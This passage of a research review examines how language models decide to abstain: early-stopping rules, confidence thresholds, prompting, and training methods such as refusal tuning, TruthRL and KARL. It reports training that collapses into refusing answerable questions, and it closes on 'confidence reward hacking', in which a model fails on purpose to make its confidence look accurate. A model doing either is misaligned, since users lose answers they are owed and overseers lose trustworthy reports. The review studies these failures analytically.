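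Questions with missing information are a better target for early stopping. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often identify missing information early but still write long traces. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for signs of this in the text by counting occurrences of 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", and checking the count every 250 tokens.

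One of their rules compares the count with what is normal for answerable questions. If the gap between phrases has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and N phrases have appeared by token t, the test statistic is

Z = (N − t/μ) / √(tσ²/μ³).

Suppose the gaps between phrases have a mean and standard deviation of 500 tokens. By token 2,000 we expect four phrases, with a standard deviation of two, so ten phrases give a Z of 3. The system stops when Z exceeds a limit set to account for repeated checks. Another rule stops the system when the density of phrases exceeds a level that few answerable calibration questions ever reach. This guarantees a maximum rate of false stops if new questions resemble the calibration questions.

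The table gives averages over 12 reasoning models and the range across four mathematics benchmarks. Xie and colleagues set all the limits using GSM8K problems, so most of the test questions were of a different kind.

| Rule | Answerable questions stopped | Unanswerable questions stopped | Tokens saved on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase count | 0.8–3.8% | 47–71% | 38–63% |
| Phrase density | 2.6–5.5% | 49–75% | 41–70% |
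| Length limit | 0.6–20.7% | 9–62% | – |

Probes on activations stopped more unanswerable questions on some benchmarks but were less reliable on new ones. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a probe stopped 3% of answerable questions on the benchmark closest to its calibration data and 31% on two others.

Even a low rate of false stops matters if unanswerable questions are rare. If 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, a rule that stops 70% of them and 3.8% of the others makes 35 correct stops and 36 false ones. These rules are also little help in detecting answerable questions that the model is getting wrong, since a confident mistake may contain none of the phrases.

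Stopping early to answer, instead of to abstain, can also save tokens. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) uses probes to end the reasoning once an intermediate answer is probably correct.

When confidence is low, a system can also let the model think longer instead of abstaining. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, forced two 32-billion-parameter models to reason for between 500 and 8,000 tokens on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. They cut off the reasoning at the limit, or added the word "Wait" if a model tried to finish early. The system released an answer only if the answer's probability passed a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

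With no confidence threshold, accuracy rose with the reasoning budget. At a threshold of 0.95, the system answered only a few problems on small budgets, nearly all correctly. Larger budgets let it answer more problems, though sometimes with lower selective accuracy. The average confidence of correct answers rose with more reasoning, even as the models solved additional problems.

Jurayj and colleagues scored a right answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as 0, −1 or −20. Under the exam rule, the −1 and −20 penalties correspond to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.952 for a calibrated score. When wrong answers scored 0, DeepSeek's R1-32B and s1-32B performed about equally well. When wrong answers scored −1, the 0.95 threshold greatly improved both models' scores, and R1-32B pulled well ahead of s1-32B at larger token budgets. The scores don't account for the extra tokens used, and with 30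 problems, each problem changes accuracy by more than three percentage points.

More reasoning thus made confidence in the finished answer more useful, whereas the linear question probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues got worse as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more. Declining a question in advance saves more when reasoning is longer, but choosing which questions to decline also seems to get harder.

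## What a model's own decision to abstain responds to

In all these systems, an operator sets a threshold on a score. A prompt can instead let the model decide whether to abstain. Researchers then have no score to inspect, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether its decisions depend on pre-answer confidence, post-answer confidence or something unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

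### Confidence recorded before the option exists

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a four-phase study of what a model's decision to abstain responds to. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions, each with one right and three wrong options, and prompted them to reply with a single number.

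In phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers measured their confidence in two ways. The first measure was the probability the model gave its chosen option, rescaled to bring it closer to the model's actual accuracy. For the second, the researchers showed the model the question and its own answer in a new prompt, and had it rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

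Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain, and GPT-4o chose it for 56.6% of the questions. It answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, compared with 63.7% and 36.3% in phase 1. Per 100 questions, abstaining removed about 23 wrong answers and 34 right ones. If GPT-4o's underlying answers stayed the same, it would have answered about 60% of the declined questions correctly. Under the exam rule, declining these questions raises the score only if the confidence target is above 0.6.

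GPT-4o's choices still depended on its confidence. The researchers modelled the chance of abstaining as

P(abstain) = σ(2.75 − 4.87 · C),

where C is the rescaled probability from phase 1 and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At a confidence of 0.4, the chance of abstaining is 69%, and at 0.8 it is 24%. It reaches 50% at a confidence of 2.75/4.87, or 0.56. (The paper puts this point at 77%, which doesn't match these coefficients.) The corresponding figures are 38% for Gemma, 68% for Qwen and 74% for DeepSeek, so the models differ widely in how much confidence they need before they answer.

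The researchers also tested whether question difficulty could explain the abstentions instead. They measured difficulty as GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the options in different orders, which is what a pre-answer estimate is meant to predict. Difficulty predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much less well than C did, with a pseudo-R² of 0.019 compared with 0.106 (zero means no better than using the average abstention rate). Adding difficulty to a statistical model that already included C barely improved its predictions. GPT-4o's decisions to abstain therefore followed its confidence in one particular answer more closely than its general chance of success on the question.

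Confidence stated in words also predicted abstention, even though it predicted correctness poorly. The first two columns of figures in the table show each measure's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The other columns show the pseudo-R² for predicting abstention in phase 2, after controlling for difficulty, the question's wording and how easily relevant text can be found in Wikipedia.

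| Model | AUROC, option probability | AUROC, stated confidence | Controls only | With option probability | With stated confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.044 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.084 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.034 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

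For every model, both measures together predicted abstention better than either did alone. The choice to abstain is therefore related to the model's later judgement of its written answer, including the parts of that judgement that have little to do with correctness.

### Changing the choice from inside and outside

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other. In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues therefore intervened on Gemma's activations. They took 25 questions on which the model preferred a correct option to abstaining by a wide margin, and 25 on which the margin was narrow. For each group, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt, and then subtracted one group's average from the other's. They added this difference to the activations for 500 new questions, or subtracted it from them.

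Without intervention, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. Adding the difference at the strongest setting lowered this to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised it to 66.5%. The activations just before the answer can therefore control whether the model abstains.

It is less certain that these activations represent confidence. The margin is the probability of the best option minus the probability of abstaining, so the two groups also differ in how close the model was to abstaining. The intervention might simply push the model towards or away from abstaining (option 5). The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the change in the probability of option 5. The intervention also had a much larger effect on how often the model answered than on how well it chose which questions to answer. Selective accuracy was 59.2% when it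 answered a third of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93%.

In phase 4, the prompt told the models to rate their answer silently and abstain if their confidence was below a threshold T, which ranged from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as T rose. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

T = 1.80 · C − 97.6,

with C in percent. A model that followed the instruction and had accurate confidence would have T equal to C. At 80% confidence, however, GPT-4o already abstained half the time when the stated threshold was only 46%. The equivalent thresholds were 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek.

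Gemma had hardly responded to the original wording. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%, so they partly selected for the response they then measured.

### An answer chosen but not yet written

The multiple-choice format affects whether this confidence counts as pre-answer or post-answer, because the prompt contains all the options and a model can settle on one before it writes anything. At the last token before the answer, a linear probe on Gemma's activations explained 58% of the variance in the option's probability and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. At the last token of the question, before the options, it explained none of the variance in either measure.

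The confidence that predicts abstention here therefore seems to be confidence in a particular answer, even though the model abstains before writing one. With an open question, the model would have to come up with the candidate answer itself, and these experiments can't show whether it does that before deciding to abstain.

The two confidence measures don't fully explain the choice either. After Kumaran and colleagues accounted for both, Gemma's activations before the answer still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, and those at the end of the question predicted it with an AUROC of 0.62. The researchers don't know what the extra information was, but it wasn't a hidden signal of correctness, because a probe trained to predict right answers added nothing to the prediction of abstention.

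### The wording of the offer

The prompt may be one influence on a model's decision to abstain. The phase 2 prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave no such warning when they added the option "Unknown" to four multiple-choice tests. Three recent models chose it for at most 7.4% of the questions.

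The same option had a much larger effect on true-or-false logic questions. The models chose "Unknown" for 34.5% of them on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" changed how often the models chose that option by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described using the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty".

When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and asked the declined questions again, the models got about 66% of them right, compared with 79% over the full set. So the models had chosen "Unknown" more often on questions that were hard for them. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions came from a bias and not from an inability to answer. But guessing gets half of such questions right, so a model that could solve about a third of them and guessed the rest would score 66%.

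In formal logic, "Unknown" can also be a correct answer, meaning that the premises don't settle the question, and both datasets contain other questions with that label. This could explain why the models said that 95% to 100% of the questions they had declined were objectively unanswerable. The option may therefore have led the models to misjudge whether questions were answerable, as well as to judge their own chance of success.

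Models' reactions to an instruction to abstain vary even more on open-ended questions. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told three models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain and tested them on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%. Without the instruction, Llama answered nearly all of them and got about a third of its answers right.

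### Reacting to the offer but not the threshold

A model might abstain more because the prompt mentions abstention, or because it compares its confidence with the stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, varied the mention of abstention and the threshold separately. The main tests used 12 checkpoints from different training stages of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA and required short written answers.

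The prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned t points and a wrong answer earned 0, which gives the same break-even point as the exam rule. In half the tests, an extra line told the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of questions on which the models abstained, without and with this line. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 are larger models that Moon added for comparison.

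| Model | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 4 / 54 | 24 / 93 | 20 / 91 | 19 / 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 12 / 58 | 80 / 97 | 70 / 97 | 68 / 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 2 / 23 | 8 / 82 | 4 / 76 | 3 / 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 / 42 | 19 / 63 | 17 / 66 | 19 / 66 |
| Phi-4 | 6 / 18 | 17 / 38 | 16 / 40 | 14 / 41 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Other wordings of the rule at 0.75 led to abstention rates between 10% and 35%. Permitting the model to say "I don't know", without giving a threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

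The flat rate of about 92% does not prove that the checkpoints ignored the rule, because a model that gave nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right would also abstain at every threshold. The results without the line are harder to reconcile with the rule, because abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. In the worst case, the final version of OLMo 3, 40% of decisions were inconsistent across thresholds. For example, the model would decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. A threshold rule cannot produce that pattern if the model's confidence in each answer stays the same.

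The model could be failing because it misjudges its confidence or because it misapplies the rule. To separate these causes, Moon showed each checkpoint its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where a strict rule-follower scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. The final version of OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated probability of 55% when the threshold was 50%, and at only 68% when the threshold was 90%.

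Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better on this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, so they could make some use of a threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. But when they answered questions in the usual way, with the extra line, they had to supply the probability themselves, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstentions by only about three points.

The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested did respond to stated thresholds. Three of the four were much larger, the questions were multiple-choice, and the prompt instructed them to rate an answer before deciding whether to abstain. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

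Abstention also responds only loosely to stated rewards. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini that it would earn 1 point for a right answer, lose 1 for a wrong one and earn 0.4 for abstaining, so it should have answered only when it had more than a 70% chance of being right. Of its answers, 41.8% were wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer to 100 points pushed that threshold above 99%, but 42.5% of the answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had more effect, and 28.5% of the answers were then wrong. But because that reward was far more than any answer could earn, the model should have abstained every time, and it still answered about two-thirds of the questions that it would have got right.

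The full method, I-CALM, combines the original rewards with a request for a confidence rating and a short list of principles about honesty and evidence. With it, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the PopQA questions and got 64.5% of those right. It averaged 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining. Without the request for a rating, it answered only 25% of the questions, so asking the model to assess a specific answer apparently made it more willing to give one.

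### Which filter the choices resemble

Abstention rates alone can't show whether a model declines the right questions. Zong and colleagues asked for a best guess after each abstention to compare the model's choices with a threshold on its stated confidence at matched coverage. With I-CALM, 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong when it chose which questions to decline, compared with 32.3% using the threshold. Gemini's own choices led to a slightly lower error rate than the threshold (32.2% compared with 33.0%), and Llama's led to a clearly lower one (51.5% compared with 57.1%).

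The paper reports a 28.7% average improvement in abstention quality, defined as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. That figure averages three percentages, and most of it comes from Llama's 78% gain. For GPT-5 mini, quality fell by 8%.

If a checkpoint abstained on 100 questions, for example, Moon selected the 100 questions with the lowest P(True) and the 100 with the lowest P(IK). Both scores came from prompts, not from trained outputs. Moon then counted how many questions in each set the model had answered correctly when the prompt forbade it to abstain.

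Using the threshold rule without the extra line, the checkpoints withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than the P(True) filter (0.068, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.122). They withheld about 6 fewer than the P(IK) filter (−0.059, from −0.119 to 0.005), a difference that could be zero. On this evidence, the models used less of the information in P(True) than the P(True) filter did, but chose when to abstain at least as well as a filter based only on the question.

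Moon calls the comparison fragile, and the detailed results support this. A model may give one answer when it has to and another when it is free to abstain. On the questions where the answer stayed the same, the differences are 0.013 for P(True) and 0.079 for P(IK). When the analysis scores the answers the model gave under the rule, they are 0.148 for P(True) and 0.021 for P(IK). The sign of the P(IK) result therefore depends on how the analysis handles changed answers. The differences also vary widely between individual checkpoints, from −0.290 to 0.188 for P(True).

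What counts as an abstention is open to dispute. The main grader, a language model, counted evasive replies as abstentions, and these made up nearly all the abstentions for nine of the 12 checkpoints. A simpler grader that looked for phrases such as "I abstain" in the first sentence found so few abstentions that the comparison was possible for only four checkpoints. For those four, the difference from P(IK) was 0.002 with the main grader and 0.172 with the simpler one. The main grader matched human labels on 97% of a random sample and the simpler one on 84%, so the main grader's results deserve more weight.

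The two filters are also hard to tell apart because they perform about equally well. Across the 12 checkpoints, the average AUROC was 0.75 for P(True) and 0.73 for P(IK), and P(IK) scored higher on all three versions of OLMo 2.

### Moving the threshold outside the model

An operator can enforce the threshold by applying it outside the model. Moon collected answers using the prompt that forbade abstention, recalibrated P(True) on labelled questions, and released an answer only if its recalibrated score exceeded t. The table compares this filter with the checkpoints' own choices when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. The last column gives the average points per question above the score for always abstaining.

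| Threshold | Coverage, own choice / filter | Selective accuracy, own choice / filter | Gain, own choice / filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% / 46% | 82% / 71% | +0.025 / +0.092 |
| 0.75 | 9% / 17% | 84% / 82% | +0.008 / +0.012 |
| 0.9 | 8% / 4% | 81% / 89% | −0.005 / +0.001 |

The filter answers fewer questions as the threshold rises. Its clear advantage is at a threshold of 0.5, where the models withheld many answers worth giving. That advantage seems to come from answering more questions, not from choosing them better. When Moon matched coverage, the answers with the highest P(True) were only two to four percentage points more accurate than those the models chose to give, and the intervals for these differences all included zero.

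These results also depend on calibrating the filter with labels from the same mix of questions it is used on. When Moon calibrated the filter on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, it let the models answer 29% of the questions and scored 0.066 points per question below always abstaining. The models' own choices scored 0.005 above always abstaining. Terven and colleagues' filter failed in the same way when they moved it from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. Calibrating on PopQA instead made Moon's filter abstain too often on TriviaQA, though it still beat the models' own choices at a threshold of 0.5.

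### Training the model to apply the filter itself

Moon also tried to build the filter into the final version of OLMo 3. The training data covered 2,276 TriviaQA questions at stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The target was the model's own answer if that answer's recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

The trained model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9, but it did not learn a general rule. At 0.3, which training hadn't covered, it answered only 17%, although a lower threshold should have led to more answers. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", coverage rose to between 93% and 94%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose (64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75), but the same instruction brought its coverage back up to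 93%.

The training targets came from judgements of finished answers, but the trained model had to decide whether to answer or abstain at the start of its reply. To see what it had learned, Moon compared it with two outside filters, one using P(IK) and the other P(True). The table shows how many more points per question each filter scored under the exam rule than the model trained on two thresholds.

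| Threshold | P(IK) filter's lead | P(True) filter's lead | Part of P(True)'s lead due to better selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| 0.6 | 0.022 | 0.068 | 0.013 |
| 0.75 | 0.014 | 0.033 | −0.002 |

The trained model performed much more like the P(IK) filter than the P(True) filter. This may be because it couldn't detect before writing an answer what P(True) could detect afterwards, but only the result at 0.5 supports this explanation well. At 0.6 and 0.75, the P(True) filter did better mainly because the trained model answered too few questions, though the model chose which ones to answer almost as well as the filter did.

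What the model learned may not have been specific to its own knowledge either. When Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer the questions that another model's P(True) ranked highest, it selected questions just as well as when trained on its own scores. Moon therefore describes the result as a sense of which questions are difficult. Qwen2.5-7B, however, selected better when trained on its own scores than on another model's. At the untrained threshold of 0.75, it scored 0.054 points per question below always abstaining before training and 0.088 above afterward, though this was a single training run tested on 500 questions.

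## Training a model to say "I don't know"

Moon's training targets came from a model's own judgements of its finished answers. Most methods for training abstention use an answer key instead, and they differ in where in the reply the model learns to abstain. Suppose a model says that A. A. Milne was born in 1892 instead of 1882. The table shows how three early methods would turn this mistake into a training example.

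| Method | What the model learns to write | Point of decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal tuning | "I don't know" | Before the answer |
| IDK token | After "A. A. Milne was born in", either "1882" (70%) or a special "I don't know" token (30%) | At the uncertain word |
| R-Tuning | "1882. I am unsure." | After the answer |

### Refusals in the training data

In refusal tuning, developers test a model on questions with known answers, then fine-tune it to reply "I don't know" to the questions it failed and to give the correct answer to the rest. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) describe early examples. The tuned model's first token determines whether it abstains, so that choice can depend only on pre-answer evidence.

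The effect of this training depends heavily on what counts as failing a question. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a comparison model to refuse questions labelled unknown. They sampled 256 answers to each question and labelled the question unknown only if every answer was wrong. A question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of getting at least one right answer in 256 attempts, so this rule trains the model to answer many questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

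Wei and colleagues call this baseline R-Tuning, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the name the same way. The original *R-Tuning* (2023) has the model answer and then add "I am sure" or "I am unsure". Results published as "R-Tuning" can therefore involve either a pre-answer or a post-answer decision.

Even the original version may make little use of the answer. If the answers in the training examples come from the answer key, they are correct in both the "sure" and the "unsure" examples. No example then pairs a wrong answer with "I am unsure", so the model can learn which questions it tends to fail but not how to recognize a wrong answer.

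*R-Tuning* reports that R-Tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters were more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered every question. Any filter that selects answers better than chance would also raise accuracy. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared R-Tuning with semantic entropy, a filter applied to the original models' answers, using three models and three sets of factual questions. When both methods answered the same number of questions, on average 29.0% of the R-Tuned models' answers were wrong, compared with 23.6% of the answers selected by semantic entropy.

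Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, avoid question labels altogether. They add an "I don't know" (IDK) token to the vocabulary and continue training on ordinary text. Whenever the model's top prediction for the next token is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct token to the new one. The part that moves is

λ = ½ · (1 − p(correct token) / p(top token)).

If the model gives "1892" a probability of 0.5 and "1882" a probability of 0.2, λ is ½ × (1 − 0.4), or 0.3. The loss is then

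−(1 − λ) · log p(correct token) − λ · log p(IDK).

If the top prediction is right, λ is zero and the loss adds a term, −log(1 − p(IDK)), which discourages overuse of the token. The factor of ½ keeps "I don't know" from becoming a better target than the correct word. But text contains many words that nobody could predict, and this loss treats a surprising adjective the same as an unknown date.

After training on a billion tokens, Mistral-7B still completed 52.0% of TriviaQA statements correctly, and its selective accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.5%. On PopQA, selective accuracy rose from 35.5% to 78.1%, but the model completed fewer statements correctly (20.5%, down from 35.5%). A semantic-entropy filter on the original model kept almost the same share of right answers (20.4%) but let through more wrong ones, about 9.3% of all statements compared with 5.7%. The method failed on the two smallest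 models Cohen and colleagues tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, which lost most of their right answers.

### Separate rewards for right, wrong and abstaining replies

Since 2025, much of this research has moved to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so answering pays when p is above 0.5. If abstaining earns a instead of 0, answering pays when

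p > (1 + a)/2,

which is 0.75 for a reward of 0.5 and 0.25 for a reward of −0.5.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on four benchmarks. When the models answered without retrieved documents, training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% of questions on average, while its right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. When Llama could use retrieved documents on CRAG, training also increased its right answers, from 48.8% to 56.6%.

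The abstention reward controls coverage much less reliably than the formula implies. In Wei and colleagues' test on CRAG, the model abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, 0 and 0.5, respectively. But when Zhang and colleagues trained models with the same three rewards, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Sometimes a lower reward led to more abstention.

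The training algorithm probably explains part of this. TruthRL uses GRPO, a common method that samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose six of eight replies are wrong and two are abstentions. Each abstention scores 1.73 after this rescaling, whether the abstention reward is −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The size of the abstention reward matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

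A reward based only on the final reply, such as TruthRL's, can train a model to abstain based on either pre-answer or post-answer confidence. Zhang and colleagues had their models reason first, so the models could draft an answer before deciding whether to abstain.

### Labels that go stale

Refusal labels are based on which questions a model can answer before training. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B by rewarding only correct answers, and its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. Refusal labels collected beforehand would have taught the model to decline many questions it could answer after training.

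Wei and colleagues tested fixed labels in reinforcement learning by rewarding the model for abstaining on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. Adding this to the three-way reward lowered the average score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed.

KARL updates the labels throughout training. If any reply in the current group is right, the method treats the question as one the model can answer, and an abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, an abstention earns +1. Suppose the model samples eight replies, its success rate is s, and the other seven replies are all attempts to answer. An abstention then has an expected reward of 2(1 − s)⁷ − 1, compared with 2s − 1 for an answer. KARL's reward therefore favours answering when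 s is above about 0.20, which includes many questions that the model usually gets wrong. The threshold for TruthRL is 0.5.

The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on Natural Questions only. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and ARC-Challenge is the multiple-choice science test. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
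|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
| Refusal tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 55.4 / 35.9 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

Refusal tuning transferred worst to new subjects. On ARC-Challenge, the original model answered 81.7% of the questions correctly, but the tuned model declined 87.8% of them. TruthRL lost fewer right answers there, but its share of right answers on BioASQ fell by 16.8 percentage points. KARL kept nearly all the right answers on the three new subjects but gave more wrong answers than TruthRL.

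Which method is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalised. Suppose a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns none. On BioASQ, KARL gave 18.7 more right answers per 100 questions than TruthRL and 5.5 more wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 3.4 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, KARL gave 14.4 more right answers and 19.1 more wrong ones, so TruthRL scores higher even with a penalty of 1. Gao and colleagues' reliability score gives the opposite ranking, with 51.3 for KARL and 26.0 for TruthRL, because it strongly penalises frequent abstention.

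A high abstention rate on a new subject can also mean that training damaged the model's ability to answer. On GSM8K, the original Llama solved 83.0% of the problems, while Wei and colleagues' refusal-tuned version abstained on 91.3%. Fine-tuning on the same kind of short answers without any refusals reduced accuracy to 16.3%, probably because the model stopped writing out its working, so many of the refusals may have been justified for the refusal-tuned model. TruthRL, by contrast, solved 84.6% of the problems and abstained on 2.7%.

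### How training can end in constant abstention

Reinforcement learning can also drive a model to abstain on everything. When Gao and colleagues used TruthRL's reward with training batches of 64, the model soon stopped answering altogether. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, and GRPO makes abstaining more likely in all such groups. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

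Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this can happen even when many questions are worth answering. Let σ(v) be the probability that the model answers, where v is a number that training adjusts, and let a wrong answer cost λ. A question with success rate p then has an expected reward of σ(v) · m, where

m = p − λ(1 − p).

This is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ), as in the exam rule. But training follows the slope of the expected reward, which is

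σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)) · m.

The first two factors multiply to 0.25 when the answer probability is 0.5, but to only about 0.0001 when it is 0.0001. The push towards answering is then 2,500 times weaker, however likely the model's answer is to be correct.

The penalty developers usually add for drifting away from the original model may not prevent this. Che and colleagues show that the standard penalty's pull back toward the original model contains the same factor, σ(v) · (1 − σ(v)), so it fades at the same time.

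The collapse they analyse occurs only if answering every question loses points on average, the model can choose to abstain during training, and the questions share the parameters that control that choice. If each question had its own parameters, the model would learn to answer the easy ones and decline the hard ones. With shared parameters, losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

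The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. The model had to choose at its first token whether to answer or refuse. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. When the researchers removed the rewards for the hard questions in a control experiment, the median stayed at 1.000.

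A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast, gave no answers for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. By the end, the median probability of answering an easy question was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65.

GRPO's rescaling also cancels the effect of the error penalty's size once answers become rare. If one reply in a group of G is an answer and the rest are abstentions, that answer scores +√(G − 1) after rescaling if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. With eight replies, the score is ±2.65 whether the penalty for an error was 1 point or 9. A penalty of 9 should make the model answer only above 90% confidence, but training in such groups favours answering above 50%.

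TruthRL's penalty is 1, so its intended threshold is 50% anyway. Che and colleagues also point out that its training questions may not meet the condition that answering everything loses points, particularly when the model can use retrieved documents. Zhang and colleagues' TruthRL models answered between 19% and 92% of the questions, so this kind of training risks total collapse but doesn't usually cause it.

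Training can also lead a model to always answer. KARL's first stage rewards only right answers on half of the training questions, to build accuracy before the model learns to abstain. When Gao and colleagues used that reward on all the questions, the model stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't restore abstention, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model still sometimes writes.

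### Rewarding accurate stated confidence

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, and the operator applies a threshold afterwards. The reward has to encourage both right answers and accurate confidence, and a natural choice is

Y − k · (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far probabilities are from outcomes, and k sets its weight.

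The choice of k matters, because a model can make its confidence accurate by failing on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. A model that tries its best, has a chance p of being right and reports c = p expects to earn

p − k · p(1 − p).

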